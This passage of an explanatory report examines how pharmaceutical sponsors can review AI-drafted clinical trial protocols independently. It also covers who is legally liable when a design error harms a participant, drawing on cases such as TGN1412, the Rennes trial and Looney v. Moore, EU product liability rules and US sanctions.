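The coordinators' corrections helped much only with eligibility criteria, which a protocol usually lists in one place. For everything else, the corrected version scored within about four points of the tool's uncorrected output. The comparison is rough, because the tool's scores cover nearly all 23 protocols, while each of the coordinators' scores covers only 5 to 11 tasks. Still, it suggests that most of the improvement came from the tool and that review added little where the facts were scattered.

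The results also call for caution because the researchers work for the company that makes the tool, the coordinators reported their own times, and an LLM did the scoring against very detailed reference answers that other LLMs had helped write. The experiment didn't compare output with and without source links, so we don't know what the links contributed. A later version of the tool scored 87.8% on average, which still leaves many problems for a reviewer to find.

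### Judging the critical choices first

Before the pharmacologist opens the treatment section of the liver trial, a colleague could ask her in writing how long doctors should observe each patient and what has to happen before the dose goes up. She gets the study reports, the article and the enrolment forecast, but not the draft. She answers that each patient needs 60 days and that nobody should receive a higher dose until the whole group has finished. When she then reads "28 days" in the draft, anyone can see that it conflicts with her written answer, which exposes an omission that the draft alone would not have shown.

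The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays either with the AI's findings beside them or after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's findings at once were at greater risk of anchoring on them, though hardly at all for life-threatening conditions. Those who judged first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them less likely to use good advice.

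Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult an LLM before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted the LLM first did 8.9 percentage points better. But the researchers planted no wrong advice, and the LLM alone did at least as well as the doctors who used it, so relying on it was a good strategy. These results may not apply to a reviewer who expects the tool to be wrong about some critical choices.

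The reviewer's opinion can also influence the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues told the LLM to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but its analysis seemed to follow that answer anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated cases, where sharing a doctor's reasoning could make the AI's later advice better or worse. So the pharmacologist should get the tool's answer in a separate session that contains only the evidence, rather than paste in "60 days" and ask whether it agrees.

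Reviewers can make their own judgement before seeing the AI tool's output, but no experiment seems to have tested this on protocol decisions. The main argument for it is that it records what a qualified person thought before the tool could influence her. It works only for a few choices in each protocol, such as the starting dose, the rule for raising it, the eligibility limits that protect people, the main endpoint, and the benefit assumed in the sample size calculation.

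### Checklists and section reviews

Reminding reviewers to check a protocol against SPIRIT, a widely used list of what trial protocols should contain, may not make the protocol more complete. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial on protocols submitted to the journal BMJ Open. Some reviewers received an email asking them to check for ten important SPIRIT items that are often badly reported. Of the 178 protocols the journal went on to publish, those whose reviewers were reminded reported 46.1% of the items adequately, compared with 45.6% for the others.

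An email reminder is a weak intervention, and the trial measured what the authors published rather than what the reviewers noticed. But a parallel trial on reports of trial results also found no clear benefit. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concludes that such reminders probably have little or no effect and that training reviewers may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

Checklists seem to help more when people use them to write. In *Enhancing reporting through structure*, master's students who wrote protocols with SPIRIT-based templates covered 8.24 of ten core items, 1.79 more than earlier students who didn't have the templates. Other things may also have changed between the two groups. The study measured whether an item was present, not whether it was correct.

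A section review should ask for specific answers rather than a tick. A reviewer can easily say yes to "Is the observation period adequate?" without working it out. A better form has blanks for the latest day on which toxicity is likely to appear, the source for that figure, the number of days between patients, and the number of people who will have taken the drug before the first result. To fill in the last blank, the pharmacologist has to divide the first figure by the days between patients, which would show whether patients are being dosed too close together.

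Specialists are worth including at this step. *The SPIRIT Checklist*, an editorial about a journal's specialist protocol reviewers, reports that they often find problems other reviewers haven't mentioned, including with the statistical analysis. They also complain that authors leave items blank or mark them "N/A" without giving a reason, which a sponsor could forbid.

### When a double check isn't independent

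Hospitals have relied for decades on a second nurse to check medicines, and their experience shows how easily a second check can lose its independence. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses double-checked over 90% of these, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the check, such as the dose the first had calculated.

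The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Almost none of them were independent, so this is evidence against the usual kind of double check but not against independent ones. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check, perhaps because they did it when something worried them. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), had called the practice's effectiveness unclear.

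The same thing happens at a drug company when a statistician says, "I get 79 per group, can you confirm?" Her colleague now knows the answer he is supposed to reach. She could instead give him the expected attack rates and the desired power, and ask him to calculate the sample size.

### Reconciling, approving and amending

Compromise is a poor way to choose between answers at the reconciliation meeting. If one answer is 28 days and the correct one is 60, the midpoint of 44 is still too short. Whoever runs the meeting should ask what evidence would settle the question and record the reason for the decision. The same applies when the expert gives way to the tool, which may have found a study she didn't know about.

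The person who approves the whole protocol then needs only a few pages instead of 120. These pages should list the critical choices, the disagreements and how they were resolved, the questions that affect more than one section, and anything still open. The approver can test the review by picking two entries and asking the specialists to explain the evidence behind them. Each specialist's attestation would describe what that specialist did, as in the specimen for the treatment section.

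An amendment can make a section unsafe without changing its text. Suppose the liver trial had used a design that lets the dose go up while earlier patients are still under observation, and the sponsor then added enough sites to enrol a patient every five days instead of every ten. The number of people who had taken the drug before the first result would rise from 6 to 12, but the only change in the protocol might be to a list of hospitals. Each critical choice should therefore have a note listing the facts it depends on, and the specialist should review the choice again if any of them changes. Software can compare the old and new texts in full, so nobody has to rely on a summary of the changes.

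### Time, volume and the right to refuse

None of these steps will work if the reviewer is too tired or rushed to do them properly. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened double checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that the risk was low. It recommends that hospitals require double checks for higher-risk situations and provide the staff to do them. When a policy only requires the check, people tend to sign for it without doing it.

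For a protocol reviewer, protected time means hours in the calendar that a manager can't fill with other work. It also limits how many protocols one person can review. If a full review takes two days and the pharmacologist has one protected day a week, she can review about two protocols a month. A drafting tool might let the company's writers produce five. The company then has to delay the other three, send them to another qualified reviewer, or accept that they will be reviewed badly.

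A reviewer also needs to be able to refuse without being penalised. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. For a pharmacologist to speak up safely, someone outside the project should review her performance, and her bonus shouldn't depend on the trial's start date. The company also has to stop a project leader from bypassing her by finding someone more willing to sign. It could require anyone who signs after a refusal to first read the refusal and answer it in writing.

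### Whether the review cancels the time that AI saves

Two days of checking for each reviewer could use up the time a sponsor hoped to save with a drafting tool. Matching the depth of the review to the harm an error could do partly solves this problem. Of the 60 sourced numbers in the earlier example, perhaps 12 affect safety or the main result. Checking those 12 and a random 12 of the other 48 takes four hours instead of ten. The reviewer could use the six hours saved to think independently about six critical choices, for an hour each.

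If two of the 48 less important numbers are wrong, a random sample of 12 will miss both about 56% of the time. That risk is tolerable for the number of gout patients in Europe but not for a kidney threshold. If the reviewer finds an error in the sample, they should check the rest of the section it came from.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, gives a reason to monitor lightly checked items when checking by risk, but not to check everything equally. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. But units with no double checks didn't differ significantly from those that checked everything, so it's hard to believe that the selective checks caused the errors. Units with more errors may have introduced selective checks in response, or units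 with selective checks may have reported their errors more candidly.

For some sections, checking an AI draft properly takes longer than writing the section from scratch. If that is true of dosing, the pharmacologist should write that section herself and leave the background to the tool. The tool saves medical writers' time, but checking its drafts takes up specialists' time, which is usually scarcer. Deciding how long to observe a patient was always part of designing the trial, though, and a sponsor that counts those hours as extra work caused by AI probably hoped to avoid that work.

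### Measuring whether the review works

The most direct measure of a review is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The errors should go into a copy of an old protocol, so that none can end up in a live trial. Catching 6 errors out of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so a company would have to combine results from many sections before it could say much about its process. It could say very little about one reviewer. There seems to be no evidence on whether regular tests make protocol reviewers better at their real work.

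Recording how people reached their answers also helps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving patients opioids, healthcare staff identified or avoided a median of six of the eight planted hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the required double check. Their catch rate alone would have made the checking look more thorough than it was.

A company can estimate how many errors a live protocol contained before review by having two reviewers check it separately. The estimate is the number of errors one reviewer found times the number the other found, divided by the number both found. In the example at the start, each reviewer finds 6 of the 10 errors. If the reviewers are independent, they have 3.6 errors in common on average, and the estimate is 36 ÷ 3.6 = 10, which is correct. With a correlation of 0.5, they have 4.8 in common, and the estimate falls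 to 7.5. Together they have found 7.2, so the company would believe that only 0.3 errors remained when the true figure was 2.8. The estimate is useful as a minimum, and it is most misleading when both reviewers are similar AIs.

After signing, a sponsor can count the design errors that regulators, ethics committees and sites find, and the amendments that a better review would have prevented. These counts take longer to collect but are harder to dispute. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, the latest version of the guideline, links gaps in protocols to avoidable amendments. New safety data can also force changes that nobody could have foreseen, so two people should classify each amendment as avoidable or unavoidable without knowing who reviewed the original protocol.

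Some popular measures would make the review worse. Counting comments rewards reviewers for making trivial corrections, and counting protocols signed on time rewards them for signing without checking. It is more informative to track the share of critical choices on which the expert's first answer differed from the AI's. If that share stays at zero for a year, the tool may have become very good, or the experts may have started reading the AI's draft before giving their own answers. The dates in the audit record should help to show which.

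## Who pays when a participant is harmed by a design error

Those dates could also become evidence in court. If an error gets through the review and injures a participant, her lawyers will want the audit record, the attestations and whatever the expert wrote down before opening the draft. Whether she receives compensation depends mostly on national law, or on state law in the United States, because the rules for running trials leave most questions of liability to the ordinary courts.

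### What the participant has to prove

In Britain and the United States the usual claim is for negligence, and most EU countries have a similar rule based on fault. Suppose the fourth patient in the liver trial, who starts on the higher dose on day 50, develops severe liver damage. She would have to prove four things about anyone she sues:

- Duty: the defendant had to take reasonable care for her safety.
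- Breach: the defendant was less careful than a competent person in the same job would have been.
- Causation: she would probably have escaped the injury if the defendant had been careful.
- Damage: she suffered a real injury or loss.

The investigator who treats a participant clearly owes her a duty of care. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), Maryland's highest court held that research itself can create a relationship that carries such a duty. A sponsor that writes dosing rules probably owes participants reasonable care too, even if it never meets them, because it can foresee the harm a bad rule would cause.

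A wrong number in the protocol doesn't prove a breach. The pharmacologist was probably careless if the article about the related drug was in her folder when she signed, but probably not if it appeared a week later. A record of the review can help either side. A dated comparison of the 28 days with the two months would be good evidence that she took care, even if she reached the wrong conclusion. But if she wrote "60 days" before reading the draft and then signed for 28 without giving a reason, her employer would find her decision very hard to defend.

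### Why causation defeated the claim in *Looney v. Moore*

The SUPPORT trial compared two ranges of blood oxygen in very premature babies, 85–89% and 90–95%. Doctors already considered anything from 85% to 95% acceptable. Too much oxygen can cause retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, and too little can damage the brain or kill. More babies died in the low-oxygen group, and more developed retinopathy in the high-oxygen group.

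Three families sued the lead investigator, members of the ethics committee and the company that made the oxygen monitors, according to Meyer's *Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment Granted in Looney v. Moore* (2015). Two of the babies were in the low-oxygen group and had neurological problems. The third was in the high-oxygen group and developed retinopathy, but didn't permanently lose any vision.

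The families lost in 2015 before the case reached a jury, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2018. Alabama law required evidence that the defendants' negligence had probably caused the injuries, but the families' expert would say only that the trial had "significantly increased the risk". Very premature babies often have these problems anyway, and the trial judge referred to "numerous other possible causes", as quoted by Global Health Rights, an online collection of health rulings.

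An increased risk can be turned into a rough probability of causation. If R is the risk among people exposed to something, divided by the risk among similar people who weren't, the chance that the exposure caused a particular person's injury is about:

(R − 1) ÷ R

The result exceeds 50% only if R is more than 2. In SUPPORT, 19.9% of the low-oxygen group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% of the high-oxygen group. R is therefore about 1.2, and the chance that the lower oxygen range caused a particular death is only about 19%. Severe retinopathy occurred in 17.9% of the high-oxygen group and 8.6% of the low-oxygen group, which gives 52%. Even that wouldn't have settled the matter for the third family, because outside the trial their son would have received ordinary care, which allowed the whole oxygen range from 85% to 95%. The trial had no ordinary-care group to compare him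 with.

The families also argued that the consent forms hadn't properly described the risks. The appeals court asked the Alabama Supreme Court whether such a claim requires a physical injury. That court declined to answer, so the appeals judges ruled based on their own prediction that an injury is required. According to the law firm Troutman (2018), most American courts would agree, though Pennsylvania's might not. Participants will therefore usually get nothing if a careless protocol endangers them but doesn't injure them.

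This doesn't mean the judges approved of the trial's design. A commentary from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, objects to calling the 2015 ruling a vindication, because the judge didn't decide whether the trial had exposed the babies to extra risk. When a claim fails on causation, the court may never examine the quality of the protocol.

### The same problem in the liver trial

The fourth patient would find it easier to prove that the drug injured her. If 5% of similar patients would develop liver inflammation without the drug and 40% would on the higher dose, R is 8 and the chance that the drug caused her injury is 87.5%.

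But she also has to show that the 28-day observation period made the difference. A careful protocol would have made the doctors wait until day 80 before raising the dose, so her case depends on what happened to the first three patients:

- If two of them developed liver inflammation by day 80, the doctors would have seen it and wouldn't have given anyone the higher dose. Her claim is strong.
- If one did, a 3+3 design would have called for three more patients on the lower dose. If the risk on that dose is 20%, R is 2 and the chance that the error caused her injury is exactly 50%, just short of "more likely than not".
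- If none did, the doctors would have raised the dose on day 80 anyway. She might have had the same injury a month later, and her claim would probably fail however careless the protocol was.

These figures are invented, and a court might reason differently. She could argue, for example, that her cancer was too advanced for her to wait until day 80, so under a careful protocol she would never have taken the drug. This argument helps her prove causation but may reduce her damages, because compensation for lost earnings and years of life depends on how long she would otherwise have lived. A healthy forty-year-old with the same injury in the gout trial could receive far more.

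In Alabama, for example, a participant who brings a claim based on consent would have to show that a reasonable patient in her position would have declined to take part if the form had described the risk. That is hard to show, because many people with advanced cancer and no other treatment would still have joined. If a drafting tool left the risk out, it is also unclear who was responsible for noticing. Clinical Leader's *Who Is Responsible When AI Helps Write The Consent Form?* (2026) describes a grey area with little formal guidance from agencies.

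### TGN1412: every man dosed before the first result

In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. The German company TeGenero sponsored the trial, and the CRO Parexel ran it. The starting dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart. Each man had severe inflammation throughout his body within 90 minutes of his infusion, and all six needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

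The first symptoms took roughly an hour to appear, so all six men had received the drug before the doctors could learn anything from the first man's reaction. That delay was about six times the ten-minute interval between doses, the same ratio as in the liver trial.

The UK's medicines regulator found no error in how the drug was made, diluted or given, and attributed the injuries to an effect in humans that earlier tests hadn't predicted. A government-appointed expert group led by Gordon Duff then recommended that such trials leave enough time between participants to see a reaction, and that sponsors of high-risk drugs consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans as well as the highest dose that animals tolerate.

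TeGenero became insolvent within months. Its insurance reportedly covered £2 million, or about £333,000 for each of the six men if split equally, which isn't much for someone who may need care for life. The men's lawyers also pursued Parexel, and the claims reportedly ended in confidential settlements. No court appears to have ruled on whether the design was negligent, so the case shows what can happen when a small sponsor runs out of money but offers little guidance on what the law requires of a protocol.

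### BIA 10-2474: a lawful protocol that protected people poorly

In January 2016, a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 in Rennes killed one volunteer, Guillaume Molinet, and put five others in hospital. The Portuguese company Bial sponsored the trial, and the French contract research organisation Biotrial ran it.

The most detailed official account is by d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), in *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, for the French government's social affairs inspectorate. They found that the protocol broke no regulation and followed the usual practice for first trials in humans. They nonetheless concluded that it didn't protect the volunteers well enough, and they criticised several parts of the design:

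- The protocol let Bial and the investigator decide together how far to raise the dose. They went from 20 mg to 50 mg without the blood-level results from the previous group, although nobody was certain that those levels would rise in proportion to the dose.
- It didn't provide for a sentinel, a single volunteer who takes each new dose before the others.
- It suspended dose increases if at least half of a group had side effects bad enough to prevent normal activities, but set no such threshold for side effects that put someone in hospital or endangered their life.
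- It had no rule for stopping the drug within a group that was already taking it.

The regulator had asked Bial for more data on the drug before authorising the trial, and the ethics committee had commented on the selection of volunteers and the information given to them. Neither objected to the plan for raising the dose. The inspectors regretted this but didn't fault the authorisation.

The inspectors also found three major failings in how the companies responded to the first serious reaction. Biotrial gave the other volunteers their next dose the morning after the first man went to hospital, without asking how he was. It didn't tell those volunteers about him or ask whether they still consented. The companies then didn't inform the regulator until 14 January, three days after they stopped dosing. The inspectors held Bial responsible for that delay and for choosing a 50 mg dose that wasn't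 cautious enough.

These findings would help a claimant prove a breach, but they don't decide a civil claim. Bial could point out that the protocol was lawful and that two outside bodies had approved it. A court will usually treat this as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, since rules often set a minimum. The regulator's experts took a similar view. *Essai clinique de Rennes*, an article in the French medical newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, reports that their chairman said the rules seemed to have been broadly followed but that people had repeatedly forgotten "common sense" ones.

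Causation was disputed here too. The expert group thought the drug's toxicity was the most likely explanation. But according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais cliniques de Rennes*, the Paris prosecutor said Molinet had long had a hidden abnormality of the blood vessels in his head that could explain his death. In many countries, a defendant has to take its victims as it finds them, so a hidden weakness is no defence if the drug set off the fatal bleeding, though it is if the weakness would have killed him anyway.

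The prosecutor opened a judicial investigation for involuntary manslaughter and injury on 14 June 2016. It was meant to establish whether criminal faults had certainly contributed to the harm or whether the harm was a scientific accident, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai de Rennes*. Almost a year after the death, the investigating judges appointed a new panel of experts. A separate inquiry concerned Patrick Ollive, who had taken 10 mg in an earlier group and whose later brain scan showed signs of an old stroke, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Essai de Rennes*. Neither case appears to have led to a public judgment on fault.

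The Rennes volunteers could claim compensation without a conviction. French law requires a sponsor to compensate people injured by its research unless it can prove that neither it nor anyone else involved in the trial was at fault. If no one was at fault, a national fund can pay. The amount the volunteers received doesn't seem to be public.

The two accidents also changed what a court would expect from a sponsor. EMA issued a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007, after TGN1412, and strengthened it in 2017, after Rennes. Omitting a sentinel participant was common practice in 2015, but a company that did so today for a similar drug would have to justify the omission. Copying from old protocols is therefore a legal risk too, because a design that was defensible when it was first written may now be negligent.

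### Compensation and insurance in the EU and the United States

Article 76 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation requires every member state to have a system for compensating participants for damage from a trial. The system can be insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent, and must suit the nature and extent of the risk. The sponsor has to include proof of cover in its application. For low-risk trials, a country can't demand extra cover if an existing scheme, such as the hospital's insurance, applies.

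The regulation leaves causation and the amount of damages to national law, so the same liver injury in the same trial could lead to quite different payments in two countries. In Germany, the sponsor's insurance has to pay even if nobody is at fault, and it must cover at least €500,000 for a participant's death or permanent incapacity. The fourth patient would have a much better claim there, because she could show that the trial injured her and wouldn't have to prove that the 28 days made the difference.

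US federal law doesn't require sponsors to compensate injured participants. For trials that involve more than minimal risk, FDA's consent rules require the form to explain whether compensation or treatment is available, but the form can say that neither is. It can't ask participants to give up their right to sue for negligence. Many sponsors promise to pay for treating an injury that the drug causes, but these promises often leave out lost wages and pain. In 2011 a presidential bioethics commission concluded that injured participants shouldn't have to pay for their own care, but Congress hasn't created a national compensation scheme.

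Insurance policies normally cap the total payout for each trial, so a design error that harms every participant can use up cover that would have been ample for one. The sponsor should also check whether its policy excludes harm connected with AI. In January 2026 the American firm Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business policies. An insurer could adopt similar wording for clinical trial policies, and an injured participant might then depend on what a small company can pay from its own funds.

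### What the new EU product liability rules cover

Under product liability, an injured person can claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

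The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A drafting tool sold before then falls under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. If the vendor updates a tool every month, it may be hard to decide which directive applies, although a substantially new version could count as a new product.

Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025, and other countries have moved at different speeds. If a country misses the deadline, a participant there can't sue a private vendor under the directive itself, but judges should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

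Even under the new rules, a vendor could argue that the harm came from information and not from its software. The directive's preamble states that information isn't a product. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a painful skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The error in the liver protocol is similar, because someone there also followed a text that gave the wrong length of time.

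The participant's lawyers would reply that a drafting tool generates advice rather than just carrying it, as a newspaper does. They would argue that the software is defective because it proposes an observation period without checking when side effects appear. This seems the better argument, because a rule that covered AI software but none of the text it produces would exempt most of what language models do. No court appears to have decided the question.

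The tool also has to be less safe than people are entitled to expect, and what they can expect depends partly on how the vendor markets it. A tool sold for "first drafts that specialists must check" can produce more errors before it counts as defective than one sold for "submission-ready protocols".

The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If the participant makes a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant documents, and if the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption. These rules should help someone who cannot find out why a model wrote "28 days".

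### Whether the signature protects the vendor

A vendor's most obvious defence is that a qualified person read the protocol and approved it. Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If the tool was defective and the pharmacologist carelessly missed the error, the participant could still recover full compensation from the vendor. The vendor could then try to recover part of that compensation from the sponsor under national law.

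However, the approval can help the vendor at an earlier stage. If expert review is part of the tool's normal use, a court may decide that the tool was safe enough when used as intended and therefore not defective. The vendor could also argue that the tool didn't cause the injury because the pharmacologist would have chosen 28 days herself. Her dated answer of "60 days" would defeat that argument. If she had never thought about the observation period, the argument would be hard to make or refute.

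American vendors probably have more protection. The law differs between states, and courts have traditionally been unsure whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go forward, but this was an early ruling about a consumer product. Many states also let drug and medical device makers satisfy their duty to warn by warning the doctor, and a vendor that has warned a sponsor's specialists might ask for similar treatment. A careless approval doesn't automatically release the vendor from liability, since anyone who sells a drafting tool can foresee that busy people will trust it.

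The EU had also planned a law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. The directive might not have covered most signed protocols anyway, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then made the decision, and most sponsors would describe a signed protocol that way.

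### The liver trial, party by party

This is how the claims might look if the drafting tool proposed the 28 days, a CRO's writer put them into the protocol, and the sponsor's pharmacologist signed the section:

| Party | The participant's argument | The main defence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | It had the article and the enrolment forecast and didn't compare them | The dose would have gone up anyway | The main target, and usually the main payer |
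| Employed signatory | She approved a number she hadn't checked | She did what a careful pharmacologist would do | The employer usually pays |
| Investigator | He had read about the two-month delay in the brochure | He followed an approved protocol | A weak claim, unless he ignored a warning during the trial |
| CRO | Its writer copied the number from chemotherapy trials | Checking the dose was the sponsor's job | Depends on what it agreed to do |
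| Ethics committee | It approved an unsafe plan | Nobody sent it the article or the forecast | Rarely pays |
| AI vendor | Its tool proposed a dangerous number | Experts had to check the output | Untested |

The sponsor is the obvious defendant because it has the information, the insurance and overall responsibility for the trial. Healthcare Law Insights (2026) calls the position "asymmetric accountability" because the sponsor answers to regulators and the vendor doesn't. The term describes regulation fairly, but an injured participant can also sue the vendor.

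In many countries the pharmacologist could be personally liable for her own carelessness. In practice the participant would usually sue the company, which is liable for what its employees do in the course of their work and is more likely to be able to pay. An employer can sometimes recover the money from the employee, but German employment law largely protects employees from this when they were only slightly careless, and California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur doing their jobs. These protections weaken if she acted dishonestly. Signing a false statement that she had compared the 28 days with the two months is worse for her than missing the problem, because insurers and employers commonly refuse to cover deliberate falsehoods.

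The investigator's liability could change during the trial. Suppose the first patient's liver becomes inflamed on day 60, and the investigator still gives the sixth patient the higher dose on day 70 because the first patient had passed the 28-day check. Following the protocol would be a weak defence, since GCP lets the investigator depart from it to remove an immediate hazard. Biotrial made much the same mistake when it failed to ask about the man in hospital. The sixth patient might therefore have a good claim against the investigator even though the fourth has none.

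A CRO can be liable to a participant even though it has no contract with her. As with the gout protocol, much would depend on whether its agreement with the sponsor included checking the doses. Even a CRO hired only to write would have a weaker defence if its writer knew that the AI tool had proposed the dose and didn't tell the sponsor.

Participants sometimes sue ethics committee members, as the families in *Looney* did. But the committee would have a strong defence if the application contained neither the article nor the forecast, and a weaker one if the brochure covered the two-month delay and nobody on the committee asked about it.

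### How contracts move the cost

When several parties are liable for the same injury, many legal systems let the claimant collect the full amount from any one of them. The parties then divide the loss among themselves, largely according to their contracts.

A sponsor usually gives the hospital an indemnity, a promise to cover its costs if a participant sues over the drug or the protocol. Under GCP, the sponsor should also provide insurance or an indemnity for investigators where the law requires it, except for claims arising from their own malpractice or negligence. The investigator in the liver trial would therefore be covered for following the 28-day rule but probably not for ignoring the first patient's results. CROs often negotiate a similar indemnity and a limit on what they owe the sponsor.

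AI vendors commonly sell their software "as is", make the customer responsible for checking the output, and limit their liability to the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose a court awards an injured patient €3 million and assigns 60% of the blame to the sponsor, 20% to the CRO and 20% to the vendor. The vendor's share is €600,000. If the sponsor pays €200,000 a year for the tool and the contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount, the sponsor has to cover the other €400,000, which raises its total from €1.8 million to €2.2 million. The sponsor could pay even more if the CRO's liability is also capped.

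The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it, and the directive forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. But many software contracts also require the customer to reimburse the vendor if someone else sues over how the customer used the tool. The patient could then win damages from the vendor, and the vendor could recover the money from the sponsor.

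Healthcare Law Insights advises sponsors to negotiate for performance warranties, an indemnity for harm specific to AI, and the right to inspect the model's architecture. It also recommends that the vendor record which version produced each output and help the sponsor answer the FDA's questions. A large drug company may get some of these terms, but a university doctor who sponsors her own trial and pays €20 a month for a general-purpose LLM will get none of them. She is also the sponsor least able to compensate a harmed participant out of her own funds.

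### Whether using AI, or refusing to, could be careless

American courts sometimes frame carelessness as a comparison of costs, following the judge Learned Hand in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

If comparing the observation period with outside evidence takes the pharmacologist a day, the cost of the precaution (B) might be €1,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance (P) that an unchecked number injures someone, and the loss (L) would be €3 million. The expected loss, P × L, is then €30,000. That is far more than B, so skipping the comparison is careless. Whether a sponsor has been careful probably depends much more on whether it made the comparison than on whether a person or an AI tool wrote the number.

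Using AI can still count against the sponsor because its weaknesses are well known. Tang and colleagues warn that every model they tested can be confidently wrong, and that no result from their benchmark should inform a real trial without expert review. A claimant's lawyer could use that warning to show that the danger was foreseeable. The lawyer could also ask whether the company had tested how many of the tool's errors its reviewers catch, which most companies probably haven't done.

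Another of Hand's cases supports the argument against refusing AI. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have let the crews hear a weather warning, but most tug owners didn't yet supply radios. The court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A claimant could make the same argument against a sponsor that didn't run a cheap AI check and missed a contradiction between two doses.

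Suppose the software costs €50 per protocol and produces 200 findings that each take two minutes to judge. At the pharmacologist's daily rate, the whole check costs about €880. An injury could cost €3 million, so the check would be worth doing if it prevented one such injury in every 3,400 protocols.

But a radio gave tug captains information they otherwise lacked, and it clearly worked. Nobody has shown that AI checks prevent injuries in trials, and they could cause some if reviewers relax after a clean result. English courts are also reluctant to find a professional negligent for following a practice that a responsible group of peers supports, as long as the practice has a logical basis. For now, a sponsor that had qualified people do the work carefully by hand should face little risk of liability for not using AI. That could change fairly quickly for simple consistency checks, whose benefit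 is easiest to demonstrate, and much more slowly for tools that propose doses.

No court in the EU or the United States appears to have decided a claim that an AI-designed protocol injured a participant. Few such protocols have been in use long enough to lead to an injury and a lawsuit, and a sponsor with insurance has good reason to settle to keep its audit record out of court. If the first claims end in confidential settlements, as the TGN1412 claims reportedly did, the next sponsor will not learn from them how a judge would treat the pharmacologist's signature.

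## Penalties for companies and for the individuals who sign

A participant can claim compensation only after an injury, but regulators and prosecutors can act before anyone has taken the drug. For some penalties, they must prove that someone lied. For others, they must prove only that someone had the authority to prevent a problem. Regulators can impose a clinical hold without proving fault.

Suppose two pharmacologists each approve the liver trial's 28-day observation period, which a drafting tool proposed. The first opened the sources, thought about the number and missed the problem anyway. The second signed without reading the section. The main US sanctions would probably treat them like this:

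| Sanction | What the authorities must show | Checked honestly but missed the error | Signed without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | The trial is unsafe, or a later-phase design is clearly deficient | The trial stops, but she faces no penalty | The same |
| Prosecution for a false statement | She knowingly and wilfully lied about something material | Not exposed | Exposed if she stated that she had read it |
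| Prosecution as a responsible officer | The company broke the drug law, and she had the authority to prevent it | Exposed in theory | Exposed in theory, and a likelier target |
| Investigator disqualification | An investigator broke the trial rules repeatedly or deliberately | Not exposed | Exposed only if she is also the investigator |
| Debarment | Usually a conviction connected with drug regulation | Not exposed without a conviction | Not exposed without a conviction |
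| Professional discipline | She fell below her profession's standards | Unlikely | Possible if she holds a licence |

### Clinical holds

FDA's most likely response to a dangerous protocol is a clinical hold, which stops the sponsor from starting or continuing the trial. The grounds for a hold include an unsafe design, an application with too little information to assess the risks, and an Investigator's Brochure that is misleading or materially incomplete. FDA could therefore put the liver trial on hold because the brochure didn't mention the two-month delay, whether a person or a tool left it out.

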